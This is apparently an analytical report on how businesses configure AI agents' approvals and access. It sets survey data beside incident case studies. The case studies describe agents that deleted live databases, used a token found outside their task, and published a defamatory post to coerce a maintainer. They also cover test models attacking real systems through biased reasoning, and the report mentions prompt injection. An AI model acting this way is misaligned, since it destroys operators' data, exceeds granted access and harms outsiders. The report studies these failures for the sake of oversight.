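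The collection is also a poor sample of operators because it consists largely of prompts for well-known AI products. Only 22 of the 407 were for autonomous agents outside programming and app building. The prompt for a furniture importer's mail agent, for example, is unlikely to be leaked. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) also studied system prompts, but sorted them by topics such as communication style, safety and available tools, so its categories don't show how forcefully a goal is worded.

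Configuration files for programming agents are more plentiful but less useful for this purpose. Their most common sections cover a project's architecture, development rules, overview and testing, according to *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026). The programmer usually gives the agent its goal later, in a typed request. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) describes two earlier studies, of 253 and 2,303 files, as covering how such files are structured and how they change.

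Even a complete collection of system prompts would leave out some instructions, because tool descriptions can also contain instructions on how the model should behave. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) captured the requests that several programming agents send to their models. In the latest version of Claude Code it examined, tool descriptions made up 77.4% of the request. An operator could write a mild system prompt and still connect a sales tool whose description includes an instruction to close every deal.

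Anthropic could probably use its existing method to measure how often system prompts put one aim above all others. For its February study, Claude read the system prompt behind each of the 998,481 tool calls, and it could have judged this at the same time. People could do some of the work by hand, since just over half of the deployed agents that Pan and colleagues surveyed had prompts of under 500 tokens, or a few hundred words. The most useful figure would be how many agents whose prompts put one aim above all others can also take irreversible actions without a person's approval.

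## Surveys of organisations that deploy agents

Outsiders can rarely read a company's prompts or permission lists, but they can survey the people responsible for them. Many firms, mostly sellers of security software, did so in 2026, and their results seem to conflict. In one survey, 70% of respondents had dropped human approvals they used to require, while in another, 70% still required approval. The surveys asked different questions, which explains much of the disagreement.

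### Approval

Illumio, a network security company, surveyed 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. In October, Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* reported that 70% of them let AI make decisions and take actions that would have required human approval a year earlier. A company that no longer approves every password reset would be in that 70% even if a person still approves every payment, so the figure is evidence that many companies have loosened some approvals, but not that they have stopped approving consequential actions. About three in ten would let an agent run a security investigation or change a production environment with nobody checking its work, which is closer to what Anthropic's advice was about.

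Darktrace, another security company, asked only about security operations centres, the teams that watch a company's systems for intruders. There, 70% said that AI could act with human approval and 14% said that it could take some actions independently. One company could truthfully give both majority answers, for example if it had stopped checking the AI's routine reports but still required a person's approval before the AI disconnects a server.

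The consultancy Avanade had the research firm Vanson Bourne interview 3,600 business decision-makers in August and September, all at companies with revenue above $500 million. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* reports that 54% to 59% of them, depending on the type of AI, said that it could either act within defined rules without routine review or finish whole processes with no human approval. The Tribune's *Indian companies trust AI with greater autonomy* reports the second answer alone for generative AI, which only 19% said completed processes from beginning to end without routine approval. Another 29% said that their organisation required explicit approval before it acted.

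About 35% would therefore have chosen the milder answer, that generative AI acts within defined rules. The furniture importer would belong in this group if it let its agent send delivery dates from the stock list and left everything else to the clerk, and it would arguably be following a sensible reading of the advice on irreversible actions. The five types of AI also include predictive analytics and process automation, which needn't involve agents.

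The news site VentureBeat, which doesn't sell security software, found signs of more caution. It asked whether companies let agents change production systems based on automated tests alone. In August, according to *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* (Plumb, 2026), 32% of respondents whose organisations used autonomous agents already allowed this for some low-risk agents or changes, 24% were building towards it, and 42% expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future. In July, only 20% had expected to keep it.

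It is hard to believe that a doubling in one month reflects a change in how businesses behave. The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at organisations with autonomous agents. The respondents to the two surveys were separate groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members who had chosen to take part. Plumb says the increase is statistically significant but warns that it may not hold for the wider market. The August group also had more people with the final say over buying AI, but this doesn't explain the increase, because support for unreviewed changes fell among them too.

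Two other studies suggest that full autonomy is still unusual in important work. HFS Research (2026) surveyed 505 executives at very large companies and found that 7% used AI with high autonomy in critical workflows. In G2's *Buyers Want AI That Acts*, 67% of 118 IT and security leaders required human approval before AI acted. G2 prepared that study for Tanium, a technology company, and researchers sorted answers from open conversations into themes. They may not have counted interviewees who required approval but didn't mention it, so the true share could be higher.

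The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals in January on a question much closer to Anthropic's advice, which was how organisations control their agents' high-impact or sensitive actions. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* reports that organisations relied on written policies and on human approval or review, without giving a percentage for either. But 39% reported only logging and monitoring after the action, which could help the importer find out who received the directors' plans but couldn't get the email back.

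Surveys also use "approval" to mean permission to use an AI tool, rather than permission for the tool to act. Delinea (2026), which sells software for controlling access, surveyed 2,250 employees outside IT and found that 76% had at some point bypassed the approval process for using AI. A clerk who connects an unauthorised assistant to her mailbox may still read every message before it goes out.

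### Access

Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research firm, asked most directly about access in a survey for Cequence Security of 202 IT and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. According to IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope*, 32.7% gave agents least-privilege access, and 34.2% checked an agent's authorisation when it tried to act. TechInformed describes the first answer more fully as giving new agents only the access required for their task. Another 38% gave agents broad standing access and reviewed it periodically.

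Even if the sample were random, the 32.7% would have a margin of error of about 6.5 points. It is also a share of organisations, regardless of how many agents each one runs. Alger (2026), reporting the same survey in *Security Magazine*, wrote instead that 33% of AI agents had least-privilege access. The share of agents could be far lower if the organisations that limit agents to least-privilege access run few of them and the others run hundreds.

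Other surveys asked how long access lasts. 1Password, which sells password and access management, surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff in the United States. The fieldwork ran from 26 May to 3 June at companies with at least 250 employees, according to Waxell's *AI Agents Touch 2x Approved Data* (2026). Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* reports that 40% of the developers gave agents persistent access to systems and secrets, so the access continued after the task ended. In Delinea's survey of 2,254 IT and security leaders, published in September, 42% said their organisation had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when a session ended, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done*.

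Persistent access is sometimes reasonable. The importer's mail agent needs the orders mailbox every day, and revoking its access each evening would add little protection. Persistent access is harder to justify for an agent set up to answer one question about last year's accounts.

Similarly, 71% of 1Password's respondents said that their agents could reach sensitive information, which many jobs require. More worryingly, about four in ten said that agents at their organisation had reached data that nobody had approved them to access. One IT manager described an agent that used its overly broad permissions to pull data from the wrong system, causing errors in the company's reports that took a while to trace.

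Delinea's respondents often limited an agent's access by giving it the permissions of the person who launched it. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 31% let agents operate under a person's identity. These permissions can go well beyond what the task requires, as with the sales manager's order-lookup agent, especially if the employee has collected them over many years.

These surveys used different questions, but they all found that agents commonly have more access than their tasks require. They don't support a precise estimate of how many agents do.

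### Confidence without restriction

EMA also asked its 202 respondents how confident they were that their agents had no more access than necessary. Almost half (48.5%) were very confident, and 94% were either very or somewhat confident. The sponsor, Cequence Security, used the 94% figure in the headline of its press release, *New Cequence & EMA Research*.

The published percentages don't show how many of the confident respondents restricted their agents. They do set a minimum, if we assume that everyone who gave new agents only the necessary access was also confident:

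| Respondents, out of 202 | Very confident | Very or somewhat confident |
|---|---|---|
| Confident that agents have no excess access | 98 | 190 |
| Give new agents only the access their task requires | 66 | 66 |
| Confident without restricting new agents this way, at minimum | 32 (16%) | 124 (61%) |

At least one respondent in six was therefore very confident without this restriction in place. Including those who were somewhat confident makes the gap almost four times as large, but busy managers may tick "somewhat confident" when they have no particular reason to worry.

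These respondents may have been right about their agents. The question about practice covered only new agents, so an organisation could have given them broad access and cut it back later. Some organisations were still evaluating agents and may have had few or none in use. A loosely defined task also makes almost any access seem necessary. For example, an agent told to "help the sales team" could plausibly need the whole customer database.

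But many respondents probably couldn't have checked. In the same survey, 47% had no automated central inventory of their agents, and 46% couldn't easily produce a complete record of what a given agent had done in the previous 30 days. The importer's IT manager might know exactly what the mail agent can open and honestly tell a researcher that he is very confident, without knowing that the sales manager has built another agent on his own login.

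Answers also change when the question becomes more specific. In Illumio's survey, 84% said they could see how AI systems accessed data, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent took. Answers also vary with the respondent's rank. In a survey described by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, 65% of top executives said their organisations had tools or processes for responding to data leaks and prompt injection, compared with 35% of staff and technicians. The executives may know of plans that the staff have not seen, or they may wrongly believe that the tools are in place.

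External audits can test this kind of confidence. In October, Delinea published a survey of 1,000 senior finance leaders in the United States and Britain. Among them, 95% were confident that their access controls would withstand an external audit, yet 26% reported access problems that had recurred in consecutive years. At least 21% were therefore confident despite a recurring problem. These controls cover employees as well as agents, so the result is better evidence about confidence in general than about AI.

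### Sponsors, definitions and apparent trends

Cequence sells protection for AI agents, and Delinea sells a way to check permissions at the moment an agent acts, the practice its survey found lacking. On 28 July, 1Password launched a product that gives an agent access for a single task and then removes it, according to SiliconANGLE's *1Password aims to cut standing access risks for AI agents* (2026). 1Password cites its own 40% figure for persistent access when describing the product.

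A sponsor can influence a survey without inventing results, by asking mainly about problems it can solve, defining a problem broadly and leading with the most alarming number. According to Delinea's press release, 87% of IT leaders say that AI overstepped its intended scope and reached sensitive data at least once in the previous year. Help Net Security writes that those leaders reported or suspected it. A suspicion is much weaker evidence of a leak, but it can still be a good reason to buy monitoring software.

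Surveys published by non-profits may not be independent either. Strata, an identity software company, commissioned *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit. This survey is separate from the January one.

Some vendors do publish evidence of caution. According to 24x7 Magazine, 98% of cybersecurity respondents to a survey by Apono, an access management company since acquired by 1Password, said security and data concerns had slowed deployments, added review steps or reduced the scope of projects. But a respondent with just one delayed deployment would count towards the 98%, so the figure doesn't show how many added a human review. Apono also has a commercial interest in reporting such concerns, because they help to sell security products.

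The surveys also differ in what they count as an agent. In Delinea's finance survey, 879 of the 1,000 respondents used "AI tools or agents" in critical business applications, but only 35% had deployed agents that performed actions. Most of the problems the survey reports could therefore have involved software that only answers questions. Avanade's survey uses even broader categories.

Joining such figures into a trend would be misleading, as the questions about written policies show. In May 2025, SailPoint, another identity security company, found that 44% of organisations had policies to secure their agents, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents have access to key data across the enterprise*. Delinea's figure in September 2026 was 99.7%, but it covered any formal policy governing the data that AI tools and agents could access, so a general data policy with one line about chatbots might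 qualify. Another Cloud Security Alliance survey found that only 31% had formally adopted a policy on the use of agents.

The surveys also measured different things when they asked about agents that overstep. SailPoint found that 80% of companies reported "unintended actions", while EMA found that 65% of respondents reported actions outside an agent's intended scope or authorised access. The lower figure in the later survey doesn't necessarily mean that agents behaved better, because an unintended action can be a harmless mistake well within an agent's permissions. EMA's 65% consists of 29% who reported a measurable impact and 36% who reported a near miss. IT Brew wrongly presents the 29% as a share of the 65%, which would mean that only about 19% of organisations had a measurable impact.

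None of these surveys reports how often agents harmed their operators in pursuit of goals of their own (agentic misalignment), and most respondents would have no way of knowing why their agent did what it did. 1Password did ask about hijacking, and 47% of developers said that an agent had taken an unintended action after following instructions buried in a web page, document, email or tool output.

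### What nobody asked

None of the surveys reports a question about how strongly operators word their agents' goals. Illumio came closest by asking respondents to name their two main controls for AI. Many chose guardrails, which Help Net Security describes as the instructions and constraints built into the AI. An operator with such guardrails could still tell its agent to maximise profit at any cost.

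The answers also show that many companies rely on instructions. Most of Illumio's respondents agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than trying to predict every threat, yet only a quarter named an explicit definition of what an agent may do as one of their two main controls, making it the least-chosen option. Raghu Nandakumara, a vice-president at Illumio, thinks that companies intend to restrict an agent once they understand it better but rarely do. Illumio has a commercial interest in that diagnosis, but written rules were an unreliable substitute for restrictions in Anthropic's espionage test.

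The surveys also don't mention asking whether respondents had read advice from Anthropic, OpenAI or another developer. The 32.7% who restrict new agents are acting consistently with that advice, but nobody knows how many do so because of it. Least privilege is decades older than AI agents, and an auditor, an insurer or a cautious IT manager could have insisted on it. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey that asked about adopted policies, respondents named frameworks such as the US health privacy law HIPAA (43%) and NIST's framework for managing AI risk (37%). A hospital that keeps its agent out of patients' records because of HIPAA would probably have done so without Anthropic's blackmail study.

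Conversely, an operator might read the advice carefully, decide that its agent's work justifies broad access, and appear in a survey as one of the careless majority. The reason for a restriction hardly matters to an operator worried about its agent's behaviour, as long as the restriction works, but it does matter to a developer deciding whether to publish more advice or build the restriction into its product.

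A better survey would ask respondents which developers' guidance they had read and what they had changed afterwards. It would then ask what one particular agent, preferably the one with the most access, can open, which of its actions a person must approve, and what goals its system prompt sets. The person who configured the agent should answer while looking at its settings. Operators who read the guidance might already have been more careful than those who didn't, so a developer could test whether its advice works by sending it to a random half of its customers and comparing the two groups' settings a few months later.

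## Incidents in real deployments

Published accounts of incidents sometimes show what an agent could access, what its instructions were and who could have stopped it. Survey respondents can report that an agent overstepped, but their answers rarely include these details. Four cases from 2025 and 2026 come with a first-hand account from someone harmed or a company involved, though these sources often have reasons to blame someone else. Three happened in real use, and the fourth is a group of safety tests in which Anthropic got its own access settings wrong.

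Failures like these can have four kinds of cause:

- Error: the agent misunderstands its situation, for example by taking a live database for a test copy.
- Excess zeal: it goes beyond what anyone asked in order to finish its task.
- Prompt injection: it follows instructions that an outsider has planted.
- Deliberate action against the operator: it understands that its operator objects and acts anyway, for a purpose of its own.

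Lynch and colleagues judge whether an action in their simulations was a mistake or misalignment by looking at what the model seemed to believe, its alternatives, its written reasoning and how it behaved in similar runs. After a real incident, outsiders usually have only the agent's actions and any explanation it gave afterwards.

### A code freeze in capital letters

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs software from plain-English requests. The agent then deleted the app's live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and about 1,200 company profiles.

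According to SaaStr, Replit used a single database for testing and live use, which Lemkin hadn't realised, so the agent could read and change live data without approval. Its task was to build the app, but he had declared a code freeze and told it eleven times, in capital letters, not to change anything. Nothing in his account suggests that the agent had a competing goal or expected to be replaced.

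SaaStr writes that the agent "panicked" when its database queries returned nothing, and then ran destructive commands. Fortune (2025) reports that this explanation came from the agent. The agent told Lemkin he couldn't restore the data, but he later did. SaaStr calls this deception, but also says the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on restoring data, so the agent may simply have been wrong.

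Lemkin had tried to protect the live data by typing instructions to the agent in capitals. Separate test and live databases would have protected it whatever the agent's reasons were, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that change within days. Replit's current documentation says the agent can't modify the live database and reads it through a read-only copy. Changes the agent makes to the structure of the test database can still reach the live one when the user publishes the app, but Replit flags any that could remove data and waits for the user's approval.

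### A token for the wrong job

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, the programming agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's live database, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the company's founder, Crane, says the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It needed a token, a kind of password for software, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. A single request then deleted the live data and the backups on the same volume in nine seconds.

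Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it could also delete data. The agent could read a file it didn't need, use the token inside, and delete live data without approval. Crane says the agent's written rules prohibited destructive commands that nobody had requested. He reports no conflict between the agent's goal and the company's wishes.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives the account of Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database. He agrees with Crane that nobody told the agent to delete anything and that the token had far more access than the work required. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens couldn't be restricted, but Abdelwahab says that narrower ones existed and that Railway hadn't made the choice obvious. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, while deletions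 requested by software took effect immediately. Railway has since added the same delay for those.

It also recovered the database. Crane had posted about 30 hours after the deletion, when his only backup was three months old and his customers had spent Saturday morning dealing with drivers whose bookings they couldn't find. Anyone who read only his post would think that three months of data were permanently lost.

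Crane was monitoring the agent when it deleted the data but couldn't stop it, according to ICAEW, a professional body for accountants. The deletion took nine seconds, so only approval beforehand could have prevented it. Even that might have failed if Crane had seen just the raw command, which identified the volume by a string of letters and numbers. He wants providers to require confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a code sent by text message.

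Newer models have made similar mistakes. In July 2026, Antipov (2026) reported in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live database for a test one, and that backups restored only part of the data. In September, Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 of a developer's files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the loss to junctions, which are links that make one folder appear inside another. Deleting through a junction can empty a folder elsewhere. Both cases look like plain errors.

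### The attack on a Matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to Matplotlib, a free charting library for Python. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal. Matplotlib requires any new code to involve a person who understands the change.

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Shambaugh says the agent then researched his past contributions and looked up personal information about him. It published a blog post that accused him of prejudice and insecurity and presented invented details as fact. Willison (2026) recounts that the agent posted a link to the blog post under the rejected code and later apologised.

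The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. Shambaugh published the operator's statement and the agent's instructions in a follow-up, The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator called the project a social experiment. The agent was supposed to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog frequently about its work. It ran in an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, using OpenClaw, free software for running an agent on one's own computer. This setup kept it from reading the operator's personal data, but it could still publish anything. When the agent mentioned comments on its proposals, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

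The agent's instructions, in a file called SOUL.md, described it as a "scientific programming God". Under the instructions, if it was right, it should not stand down or let anyone bully or intimidate it. It was also not to be obnoxious or leak private information, but "Everything else is fair game." These instructions encouraged the agent to treat a rejection as a fight, though they didn't put one goal above all others, as "nothing else matters" does.

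It isn't clear who wrote all of the file, because it included an invitation for the agent to update its own instructions, and the operator doesn't know when the line about not standing down appeared. An operator could carefully follow Anthropic's advice on goals on the first day and have an agent with differently worded instructions a month later. Making the file read-only would prevent such changes.

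The deployment lacked a safeguard requiring approval before publication, and the operator says they didn't read the post first. Limiting the agent's access protected the operator's data but did not protect Shambaugh, because the agent could attack him using public information.

The agent's conflict was with Shambaugh, an outsider who had rejected its work, not with its operator, so the case isn't agentic misalignment in the strict sense of acting against an operator or user. Lynch and colleagues still describe it as a real-world warning sign and say the agent was trying to coerce Shambaugh into changing his decision. That resembles the simulated blackmail, except that this agent published its material immediately instead of threatening to.

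Shambaugh personally estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without the operator's direction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. The agent was active for 59 hours without a break, and it researched and wrote long posts faster than a person could have. But the operator is anonymous and could have invented the instructions, and no outsider has the agent's full logs.

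The operator also switched between models from several companies so that no single company saw everything the agent was doing, which would have made it harder for any developer to spot the problem. The agent kept running for six days after the attack.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models entered outside organisations' systems. All four occurred during cybersecurity tests, not customer deployments, and the models ran without the safeguards against misuse that Anthropic's released products have.

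Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the lapse behind the first three incidents. Each model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt said the model had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open. So the models could reach real systems and act on them without approval. The prompts didn't say which systems were out of bounds, and nobody was monitoring the runs closely enough to step in.

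Claude Opus 4.7 obtained passwords and accessed several hundred rows of a real company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published malware that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's systems. The testers had asked the models to break into something, so there was no goal conflict in the usual sense.

In August 2026, Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks its testing partners to verify that each environment is isolated, monitor runs live, and state what the model may and may not access. It also tells them to word limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that the model has no access. If such a claim is false, the agent has no instruction against using that access. Operators can easily word their own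 prompts the same way.

Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it thought the models had attacked real systems because they believed these were part of a simulation, and it called the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they had written. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

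Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. It found no goal beyond the assigned task and no attempt at concealment. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. In reruns with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model attacked much less often, which supports stating limits explicitly.

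In the fourth incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. A working way to abort the task might have prevented this.

### Sorting the cases by cause

The published accounts support some classifications better than others:

| Case | Likeliest cause | Confidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent at SaaStr | Error or excess zeal | Low | The explanation comes mostly from the agent |
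| Cursor at PocketOS | Excess zeal, combined with an error about what the deletion would affect | Moderate | Only the agent's explanation supports the error |
| MJ Rathbun | Deliberate attack on an outsider, encouraged by its instructions | Moderate | The operator may have directed it |
| Claude in Anthropic's tests | Excess zeal, with biased reasoning about whether the targets were real | Fairly high | What the models believed is still uncertain |

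None of the four incidents is a clear case of an agent deliberately acting against its operator. None shows signs of prompt injection either, but nobody has published full logs of the first three, so a hidden instruction remains possible in those.

Agents' confessions are weak evidence of why they acted as they did, because an explanation written afterwards may not give the real reason. Asked why it had deleted the PocketOS database, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, and listed the rules it had broken. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about its incident, the model answered inconsistently and admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see what it wrote.

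Anthropic's classification deserves more confidence because its researchers had complete transcripts and could rerun the models. Nobody could rerun the model behind MJ Rathbun's post without knowing which model it was. Even so, Anthropic revised its conclusion within six weeks, and METR is now investigating the incidents independently. An operator that wants to know why its agent misbehaved should keep full logs, including the model version and the agent's instructions at the time.

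### How incident collections choose their cases

Several organisations collect incidents systematically, but they depend on someone making the failure public. The AI Incident Database accepts submitted reports, mostly news stories and posts like Shambaugh's. Its Matplotlib entry has six reports, and its Replit entry, on the *SaaStr* page, has five. The two entries' titles include the words "allegedly" and "reportedly", so an entry doesn't mean that anyone has verified the story.

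The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that draws on news coverage. The AI-generated summary in its *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists significant data loss but doesn't mention that Railway recovered the database. Most coverage of the case traces back to Crane's post, so a large number of articles isn't independent confirmation.

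These methods are more likely to pick up failures that are sudden, visible and easy to describe. Programmers also tend to post about their tools, and a missing database is hard to overlook. A mail agent that sends a salary list to the wrong supplier may go unnoticed. Anthropic's July disclosure covered three organisations, and the two that Anthropic had managed to contact hadn't detected the intrusions themselves.

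Without waiting for complaints, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six that had affected outside organisations. It missed the fourth incident in this review and found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to examine the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no further cases of similar severity. Few operators could search on that scale.

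### Why incidents give no rate

One well-documented deletion shows that an agent can delete a live database despite written rules. Estimating how often this happens would require the number of failures and the number of comparable agents or tasks, and public incident collections contain neither. Ten published deletions could come from a thousand agents with broad access or from ten million. If reports doubled in a year, agents might have become more dangerous, more common or more newsworthy.

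Even the rate from Anthropic's first search, six runs in 141,006 (about one in 23,500), is of little use to operators. The models in that search had been told to break into something, and few ordinary businesses give such instructions.

For the same reason, incidents can't show how much each missing precaution matters. The agents at SaaStr and PocketOS could delete live data without approval, but so can many agents that never do. Looking only at incidents also leaves out operators whose precautions worked. Measuring the benefit of requiring approval would mean comparing similar agents with and without it, including those that caused no trouble.

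Reports of prevented failures would be useful evidence, but companies rarely publish them. If the importer's clerk refuses to let the agent email the redundancy list to a supplier, nobody outside is harmed and nobody has a reason to write about it. If the company published the near miss, customers and attackers would learn that the agent could open the list.

Anthropic published three such cases from its own offices when it was promoting auto mode. In one, Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, it tried to shut down processes and delete resources, which would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of AI chips. In the third, a user asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to get full administrative control. The classifier blocked all three attempts, but these cases don't show how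 often it fails.

At Gusto, the classifier blocked at least one action in about 10% of Claude Code sessions since mid-May. That figure doesn't show how many incidents the classifier prevented, because some blocks may have averted serious damage while others may have stopped a harmless command or one that a programmer would have caught anyway. To tell them apart, someone at Gusto would have to work out what each blocked action would have done.
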